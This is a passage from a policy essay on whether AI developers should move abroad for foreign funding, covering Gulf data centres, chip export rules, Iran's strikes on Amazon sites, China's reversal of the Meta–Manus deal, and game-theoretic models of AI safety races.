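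The paper also warns that if American developers come to rely on computers in a host country, the host can use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and that the host's bargaining power grows once the data centres are built. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the analogy imperfect and doubts that AI data centres will ever be so concentrated. They are very far from it now. Losing the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would have little effect on American companies' total capacity, but losing five gigawatts would reduce it much more.

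The fourth risk is physical attack, which Iran had already demonstrated by the time the paper came out in August.

Critics also fear that the United States will lose part of its AI industry. It would lose computing capacity that American agencies could inspect, defend or requisition. Jobs would be a smaller part of the loss than in most industries, because large data centres employ few people. The Emirati investment in American data centres offsets some of the lost capacity.

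The worry that one developer's move will lead others to follow comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei's 2025 memo described this as a race to the bottom, and later events fit his description fairly well. The American companies that can now bring advanced chips into the Emirates without individual licences include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. With so many competitors able to do this, a company that declines has to believe that its caution is worth the lost capacity. But permission to import chips doesn't prove that each company wants to train its best models there.

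Brookings leaves estimates of how likely these risks are to later papers in its project. It concludes that none of them necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable, and that the useful question is which computers and kinds of work can go to which country, and on what conditions. That is a sensible way to divide the problem. But Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google is one of the companies that could build in the region.

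The argument between Washington think tanks and AI companies is mostly about American security and tends to leave out the people who live in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi already has a citywide network of surveillance cameras called Falcon Eye, and much more computing capacity would let officials search and combine what such systems record. Residents have little chance of challenging this in court or in the press. A developer that rents computers from G42 need not take part in the surveillance, but the deal that supplies those computers also supplies chips to the state's own companies.

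### The conditions on the chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States began to require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The requirement also covered chips made abroad with American technology. The Gulf states could not fill their data centres without American permission, which gave the United States a strong position in its talks with them.

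The US government gave Gulf companies access to advanced chips gradually. Nvidia's first licence under the 2025 deal with the Emirates covered only data centres that American companies would operate, and G42 got nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s each. Based on Epoch AI's comparison of chips, the full amount would give each company roughly as much computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger site in China.

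Both companies had to meet what the US Department of Commerce called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Little about these requirements is public. The broader agreements include terms to stop sensitive technology reaching hostile countries, but Bloomberg's sources would not describe the security conditions, according to a version of its report in The Edge Singapore. An earlier American scheme for approved data centres, from 2024, gives some idea of what such conditions can involve. It required operators to explain who their customers were and how they protected the site, to report regularly, and to let American officials inspect the site.

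In July 2026 the department relaxed the rules for the Emirates much further, moving the country into its most trusted export group and publishing a list of companies that can receive advanced chips there without a licence. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the Emirati government and G42 have this approved status alongside the American firms. The Commerce Secretary decides requests under the rule within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

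Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) summarises the department's reasons: the Emirates is a major defence partner and America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and it signed the 2025 technology agreement. These may be good reasons to trust a government, but they don't include a record of successful inspections at G42's sites, and only eight months had passed since G42's first approval. A licence also lets officials attach conditions to each sale and withhold the next one if a buyer breaks them. Officials lose that routine check when they stop requiring licences, though they can still strike a company off the list.

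Outsiders can't tell how well anyone enforces the conditions. Neither government has published the full terms, so a journalist who found a breach might not recognise it. Congress could change this by giving an inspector general power to demand documents from the companies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. For now, the arrangement depends on two governments and a few companies, all of which want the campus to succeed.

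Even if the export conditions were perfectly enforced, they would cover only part of oversight. They are meant to keep chips and models away from China. They could stop a smuggler or a spy, but they don't make anyone responsible for checking whether OpenAI has tested a model properly or lost control of its agents. American and European rules on AI safety might still apply to the company.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

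The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that two in the Emirates took direct hits and that a drone that struck near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression systems ruined more equipment.

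Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The claim has some basis, because the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes affected any of that work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, calls the attacks the first known deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war.

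Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that if a fire or power cut stops one, the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so backup plans that relied on spreading work across zones in the same country failed. Christian reports failures at three large Emirati banks, at payment companies and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move them to other parts of the world.

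Some of those customers could not legally do so. Government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the damaged sites to recover.

In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and that it had "exhausted every option" for data left in Bahrain (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It was still working on the two other Emirati zones. The whole Bahrain region was offline, though Amazon had reported damage to only one site there in March. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the company is replacing the damaged infrastructure and remains committed to both countries. Most customers had been able to resume their work elsewhere.

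Iran has threatened Stargate UAE as well. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

Six people told Reuters that the Emirates was revising its design for the campus in response to the attacks, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase would stay in place, with extra protection. The Straits Times could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or what the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned", and in October it was still describing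 a single campus of 10 square miles.

Experts disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that an attacker can shut down a whole site by hitting some of its cooling units, and he expected such attacks to spread beyond the region. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Brookings doubts that the available defences would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

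Investors and governments still backed the region after the strikes. Washington relaxed its chip rules four months later, and most of Humain's new contracts date from the autumn. These backers may have expected the war to end before the data centres were finished, or judged that the region's money and power were worth the risk.

### Why the danger of attack is a separate problem

The strikes have little to do with weak oversight, though they are sometimes used as a general argument against trusting the Gulf with AI. A lasting peace between Iran and its neighbours would remove most of the danger from drones without making courts or newspapers in Abu Dhabi any freer. Israel and Taiwan have independent courts and a lively press, but missiles could still hit a data centre in either.

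The two problems also count against moving in different ways. A developer goes to the Gulf for more computing capacity, so the chance of losing some of it to an attack reduces the expected benefit. The developer can limit that loss by keeping copies of its work elsewhere, as most AWS customers were able to do, although each extra copy of a model's weights must also be protected from theft. Weaker oversight makes the developer's mistakes more likely to go unnoticed or uncorrected, which could harm people anywhere, and protecting the site from attack does not by itself improve oversight.

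Hardening a data centre against attack may make it less accountable. Managers of an underground site beside an air base have a real security reason to turn away reporters, keep the layout secret and restrict what employees say. The same secrecy would shield them from scrutiny if something went wrong with the AI. A developer that agrees to a hardened site should therefore settle in advance which outsiders can enter it, because nobody will want to let them in after the next attack.

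### What the case shows about moving everything

No frontier developer has tried to move entirely to the Gulf, and the companies involved have found that they don't need to. OpenAI expects to operate a large cluster in Abu Dhabi from its headquarters in San Francisco. The Emirates wanted the deal without getting OpenAI's staff or legal seat, and even agreed to invest in data centres in America. For large companies, this is strong evidence against the fourth premise of the founders' argument, that there is no acceptable way to get the money without moving. But OpenAI could bargain for these terms because Abu Dhabi wanted its models. The founders with eight months of money have no models to offer, so a host might well insist that the whole team move.

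The Gulf projects also do not show that a full move would be safe, even if Stargate UAE runs for years without an accident, because much of its protection comes from what remains in the United States. OpenAI's engineers in California can talk to reporters and prosecutors about what happens on machines in Abu Dhabi, and American officials approved chips for American operators before approving any for G42. If OpenAI itself became Emirati, its staff would lose that freedom to speak, and American officials might begin to treat the company more like G42.

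A developer that has placed only some of its computers abroad can also survive losing them. If OpenAI fell out with the Emirati government, or if a missile hit the site, it could continue its work in the United States. A project with its seat, staff, weights and computers all in one country would have no such fallback, like the Emirati banks and agencies that were required to keep their data at home and could not move it abroad when drones attacked.

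## Can the state a project leaves still control it?

OpenAI can use computers in Abu Dhabi while its legal seat and staff stay in the United States. By contrast, Manus, an AI start-up that began in China, moved its headquarters and leadership to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China. The following year, China was still able to undo the company's sale to an American buyer.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

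Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks on its own.

Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus that May. Manus then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated to get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Berger (2026), writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says instead that Manus moved its top executives but only shrank its research teams in Shanghai.

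On 29 December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it was assessing the sale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, officials warned AI founders against transferring talent abroad. China also imposed a travel ban on Manus's founders, according to a Financial Times report cited by Potkin, Kok and Fu of Reuters in April.

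On 27 April, an office under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, issued a one-sentence notice prohibiting Meta's acquisition of Manus and telling the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The agency used a national security review of foreign investment, under measures in force since 2021, rather than antitrust law or export controls, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported use of those measures to prohibit a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

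Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, so the measures did not obviously apply. They cover foreigners who buy shares or assets of Chinese companies and those who invest in China "in any other form", according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *China Issues Rules Governing National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment* had warned that this last category could be very broad, depending on how officials interpreted "investment". In the Manus case, they interpreted it broadly. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer quoted in Ang's *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (2026), said regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to the technology's Chinese origin.

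Outsiders have had to infer the rest of Beijing's reasoning. Stefanie Kam, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks Beijing cared about where the early research took place and who would control the core technology after the sale. She adds that anyone who buys a frontier AI company is also getting its engineers. On this view, most of a company's value can still come from work done in China even after it changes its address, owners and branding.

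Meta maintained that the deal had complied fully with the law, but it gave way. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the sale, to satisfy regulators in places it did not name (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). By 3 September it was running independently under its original founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

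China had no authority over Meta's offices in California, but it could apply pressure in other ways. It could keep the founders from travelling, and Meta earns large sums from Chinese advertisers. Meta and the founders' company could not appeal the security review decision in China, because the Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final.

### What the companies wanted from Singapore

Businesses trust Singapore's courts in commercial disputes, and its government has a long record of clear regulation. Berger finds that it enforces China's technology controls as well as America's. The country's press is much less free than Japan's, but a company arriving from China gives up little outside oversight and may gain some. So although the Manus case is good evidence about the reach of a home state, it is poor evidence about the danger of moving to a host with weak oversight.

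Capital was a large part of the attraction. Berger notes that Zhipu and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI developers, had listed in Hong Kong at less than $7 billion each, while investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Americans had much more money to invest, and American rules restricted how much they could put into Chinese AI companies.

Customers mattered too. Kerry Goh, an investor who advised two former Alibaba executives on setting up an AI video company in Singapore, told Reuters that foreign clients are reassured when a start-up's intellectual property is there, where neither China nor the United States controls it. Reuters published the comments on 24 April, three days before China ordered the reversal of the Manus sale.

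Access to chips gave Chinese companies a reason to move the parent company abroad instead of just opening an office there. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need an American licence for advanced chips wherever they are, according to a Crowell & Moring (2026) note on official guidance from May. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), American officials refuse these licences by default. The rules still cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but a company whose ultimate parent is Singaporean at least falls outside their wording.

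These companies were largely practising regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense, since many would have had little reason to move to Singapore if it had offered the same legal position as China. But they were mainly trying to escape limits on money, chips and sales, along with Chinese controls on their business, and nothing suggests they left to avoid safety inspections.

China also put pressure on MiroMind, a start-up that had moved out of China and opened offices in Singapore, Japan and the United States. Chinese authorities told it not to send talent abroad, according to a Washington Post report that Potkin and colleagues cite. MiroMind's parent, Shanda, told Reuters only that it develops AI projects across countries. Kam reports that MiroMind has since distanced itself from American businesses. Such an instruction can work even when officials have no sale to block, and they never have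 to publish it.

### The powers a home state keeps

Home states keep some control over their citizens after a company leaves. Tan Yinglan, who runs the investment firm Insignia Ventures Partners, told Reuters that setting up in Singapore works for Chinese founders only if they no longer hold a Chinese passport and their company has no engineers in China and keeps its revenue, data and headquarters elsewhere. Few start-ups could meet all these conditions in their first year abroad. Even founders with new passports may have parents or children in the home state, and officials there can stop them leaving again if they visit. Some control begins before anyone moves. An executive at Bright Data, an Israeli company, told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government.

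Tan and Wiendieck disagree about how much a clean break would help. Tan's conditions imply that a founder who cuts every tie can escape the state's control. Wiendieck expects any AI start-up founded in China to face intense scrutiny if it tries to sell to an American buyer, wherever it is registered. The Manus case can't settle this because the company, according to Ang, still had a presence in China. A company can't change where it was founded, so if Wiendieck is right, preparation will do little for a developer in Manus's position.

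States can also require a licence to send technology or data abroad. This affects almost any move, since a project is worth little without its code, research and models. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a licensing category for some model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category. An American developer taking its weights abroad therefore faces looser controls than officials once planned. But the US government can act quickly. In June 2026, it barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Ang.

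Investment reviews can block money entering or leaving a country. China blocked a foreign buyer, and the United States restricts what its own investors may put into Chinese AI. A US committee, CFIUS, also reviews foreign investment in American businesses, so founders who took a foreign government's money before leaving could need CFIUS's approval. A home state can also make it harder for investors to sell their shares later. Withers, a law firm, reports that China's securities regulator is discouraging Chinese businesses from listing in Hong Kong through offshore holding companies. Investors who expect to be unable to sell their shares will pay less for them, or may not invest at all.

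A state that controls the supply of chips also has power over projects that were never based there. The United States used this power against Chinese companies in November 2026, when it closed a years-old loophole in its export controls.

### The American rule on rented chips

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but the companies could still rent time on those chips in other countries. An engineer in China could log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there. American officials had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

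Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained models this way, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hwang's (2026) Korean article *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다*. This was in effect a partial relocation, since the companies put some of their computing abroad but kept their headquarters, staff and ownership at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent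 is in one of those places. Officials will decide applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. This is less than a hundredth of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

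A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several smaller sites, because data centres that share resources over a network count as one. A site that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The chips they already have will keep working, but a data centre that can't buy new ones will soon fall behind its competitors.

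The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the suppliers report regularly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the American government may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their status under its export controls. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, had warned in April that the great powers might come to see the city as a grey area for technology transfers and restrict it.

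Companies soon felt the effects. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)). Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The companies that own the data centres are also at risk. DayOne, a Singapore operator, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. In October it secured about $3.7 billion more in financing to expand in Malaysia. If American officials refuse the licences, DayOne might have to repay that money without its main tenant.

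Some renting abroad may continue, since officials can grant licences and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. But although renting American chips was legal for years, within a week of the rule's announcement Chinese developers could no longer depend on it to build a frontier model.

### What a developer stands to lose

A developer that moves can lose its home state's protection and still be subject to its power. Under the American chip rule, for example, suppliers can ship chips without a licence to an American AI company that trains its models in Singapore, as long as its parent company remains in the United States and the suppliers file their reports. If the company moves its legal seat to Singapore for a better offer, it loses that exemption, and officials in Washington can decide whether it gets any further advanced chips.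 They would also still have authority over its American founders and engineers.

The home state may also act after the developer has moved. Manus laid off its Chinese staff in 2025 and sold itself that December, but China did not prohibit the deal until the following April. Cancelling a sale does not bring back laid-off staff or reopen old offices. Manus survived and kept its founders, but a project with less money might have closed before finding someone to finance a buyback.

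If the founders with eight months of funding think there is a one-in-four chance that their home state will block the foreign money, they should count only three-quarters of its expected benefit. They should still count the full cost of the move and the full loss of oversight, because both begin when they leave. Money paid over ten years is especially at risk, since either their home state or the country that supplies their chips could change its rules before the last payment.

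Founders can reduce this risk by asking the home state for clearance before they commit to moving. Kam proposes that Southeast Asian governments ask incoming AI companies who can direct them, where their core technology came from, how they get their chips, and whether their staff or assets still have legal duties abroad. Founders could usefully answer the same questions before they leave. A government may refuse to give a binding answer or change its mind later. But founders who avoid asking because they expect a refusal have good reason to doubt that the money will last.

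### Why this control need not make a project safer

A defender of moving could argue that if the home state can still control the project, less oversight is lost than critics fear. This argument partly holds for laws that apply wherever a company sells its product, such as the European Union's AI Act. It is much weaker for the powers that China used against Manus, which states use mainly to decide who gets a technology.

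By Kam's account, Beijing was concerned about Chinese know-how, talent and control, not about whether Manus's agents might do something harmful on a user's computer. The American rule is about national security too. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers of letting Chinese companies train on American chips. Keeping the chips from a hostile military might prevent some of these serious dangers. But like the conditions on chips for the Gulf, the rule requires suppliers to check their customers, not whether the models are safe.

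States could use the same powers for safety. The United States, for example, could grant a chip licence only if the developer lets independent evaluators examine the models trained on the chips. The host of a project abroad could not easily remove this oversight, because the developer would need the next shipment of chips.

Control by the home state can also reduce oversight. If the sale to Meta had stood, Manus would have belonged to a company that American prosecutors can sue and whose employees can talk to reporters. China's order may therefore have left Manus's agents with fewer outside checks.

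## Does refusing make a difference if someone else will take the money?

Founders who admit that moving would mean much less oversight may still think that refusing would change nothing. A government that wants an AI project will keep looking until it finds one. If they turn the offer down, another team may sign the same contract a few months later and build the same project in the same country.

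Written out in full, this replaceability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we refuse, the host will give the money to another developer.
2. That developer's project will do at least as much harm as ours would.
3. Accepting is wrong only if it makes things worse than refusing would.
4. So accepting is not wrong.

Politicians defend arms sales in the same way. Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument" in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* and gives the example of Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary. When it emerged that Hong Kong's police had used British tear gas on protesters, Hammond said they could have bought it from the United States.

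The third premise is a moral claim, and people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results will reject it. They still have a reason to care about the other two. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration.

### Glover's chemist

The best-known analysis of the argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). It describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Few people take the excuse seriously in such cases, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

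The popular reply "What if everyone did the same?" has to be applied to this scientist's actual choice, which is to take a weapons job that an equally able person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the world would have the same weapons as if they had all refused, even though the result would be terrible if every chemist worked on weapons. Another reply is that a decent person keeps out of evil even when it will happen anyway. Glover objects that other people may be harmed because that person refused to take part.

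He gives more weight to the side effects of accepting, several of which apply to AI founders. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, avoid making weapons research more respectable among his colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. LessWrong commenters had a similar worry about the Singularity Institute when its research director was working with the laboratory in Xiamen.

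Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired. The scientist would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts he could keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. Founders who plan to take a government's money and quietly resist its demands would be in a similar position.

Some side effects grow as people react to one another. Glover calls these spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. If one developer's move makes the next developer's move easier to defend, the first move's total effect could be much larger than its direct effect.

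Glover does not think side effects always defeat the argument. If the chemist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can find no other work, his refusal may achieve nothing, and Glover concludes that taking the job is permissible. On this view, a refusal can make more difference when whoever refuses is famous. Newspapers around the world would report it if OpenAI turned down a government's money on principle, but hardly anyone outside the host's ministry might hear of it if founders with eight months of funding did the same. The founders would need a different reason to refuse, such as evidence that nobody was waiting to replace them.

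### Would anyone really replace them?

They need that evidence before they sign. Christensen distinguishes the claim that a sale made no difference from the claim that it will make none. A seller who ignores signs that no one else is offering the weapons isn't excused by finding a rival supplier afterwards. Founders should likewise be able to name another team the host is considering and say roughly what it could build.

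Even if a rival would take the money, it may not be a replacement for the company that refuses. Christensen notes that when more firms enter an arms market, prices can fall and a brutal regime can buy more weapons than before. The extra seller then adds to the harm. A rich host may likewise be able to fund several AI projects at once, so refusing its money may leave it with one fewer. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invested in Anthropic, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

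Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises comparing oneself only with the next person in the queue, because that person leaves another post empty, which someone else then fills. If a second team accepted the offer in the founders' place, it might give up an investor at home, who could then fund a third team. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that promoted the idea of replaceability. The charity later warned, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), that anyone who uses the idea to claim a low impact needs a much more detailed analysis.

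But if the host really does have one place to fill and a second team ready to take it, the founders' conclusion should depend on what that team would do.

If another project would take the money and do the same work at the same speed and with the same care, refusing it makes no difference. Something like this happened in Xiamen, where Goertzel announced that he would take over de Garis's laboratory after de Garis retired. If refusing makes no difference, that removes an objection to the move, but it also leaves the founders with no reason to go except their own benefit.

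If the second team would be more reckless, the founders may have a positive reason to accept the money. In a parallel case, the Canadian oil company Talisman sold its share of a project in Sudan in 2003 after pressure from human rights campaigners. Sudan's government was using oil money to fight a civil war. India's state oil company, which was much less exposed to such campaigns, bought the share. Production continued, and the campaigners lost most of their influence over the project.

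Developers are poor judges of whether they are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving AGI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each group may have been right, but each also added a competitor. A careful team must also be able to stay careful after it moves. If the host can order any developer to skip a safety test, a careful team may end up running the same project a reckless one would. The founders' good character is therefore a weaker reason to accept the money when oversight is weaker.

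Refusing gains time if the second team would build something smaller or take longer, which is likely when the founders have a rare skill or design. How much that time matters depends on who else is ahead. Delaying a minor project by a year would hardly change when someone first builds a dangerous system, though it could affect whether the host controls one.

A leading developer's refusal could have a larger effect, because its rivals partly depend on its progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. Faster American progress would likewise speed up Chinese companies, so a lead that a developer gains by moving may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent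 in thirteen months.

### A model of the race

The replaceability argument treats other developers' conduct as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of AI competition without that assumption. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be based on what the others will do.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

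A high *μ* means skill counts for much more than cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

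*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

On these figures, the effect of accepting the money depends on whether the founders would add a project or take another team's place. Suppose three teams are already racing, nobody knows anyone's capability, and the founders' company will close without the foreign money. If nobody else would take the money, accepting it adds a fourth team and raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%. If another team would take it, there will be four teams either way, so refusing leaves the chance at 50%.

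Less enmity makes the race safer. With four ignorant teams, lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. A move could increase enmity if it took a developer into a country that its rivals' governments regard as an enemy.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it cuts precautions if a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to some of these patterns. For instance, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

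The paper doesn't model a regulator, but we can use its assumptions to work out what would happen if one team escaped one. Suppose a regulator makes all four teams take full precautions, so the risk is zero. One team then moves out of reach. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, it does best by lowering its safety to about 75%. Its chance of winning rises from 25% to about 37%, but its chance of winning without a disaster rises only to 28%. Everyone else now faces a 9% chance of disaster. If the home state then drops its rule so that the other three can compete, all four settle at 50% safety and the risk rises to 50%, so most of the danger in this example comes from the others following.

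The model is too simple to give real probabilities, and nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for actual AI companies. Its teams differ only in capability, so it can't represent a careful founder taking a reckless rival's place. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't observe the others and respond.

### When developers can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, and self-interest alone makes them hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself, so what one firm does may depend heavily on what it expects the other to do.

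In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 result is close to the opposite, because those teams had no chance to respond to what they learned. Real developers do respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to the effects of a move. Rivals would find it harder to watch a project in a country where employees dare not talk, and they may speed up because they fear progress they cannot see.

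A third model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), estimates what one company achieves by slowing down alone. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the results change a good deal under other assumptions.

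In Gan's model, if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Risk falls, but much less than under the common rule. This suggests that restraint by one company achieves something, but that setting a good example is not enough. Gan adds that whether rivals respond this way depends on how the commercial prize is divided.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. It analyses the choices of 338 of the volunteers who played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end.

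Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but found no difference. Players seemed to respond to their opponents instead. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were roughly 80% higher after an opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the findings are suggestive at best. The game also put the risk on the player who took it, while an AI disaster would fall largely on other people.

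### Do firms leave, and do states lower their rules?

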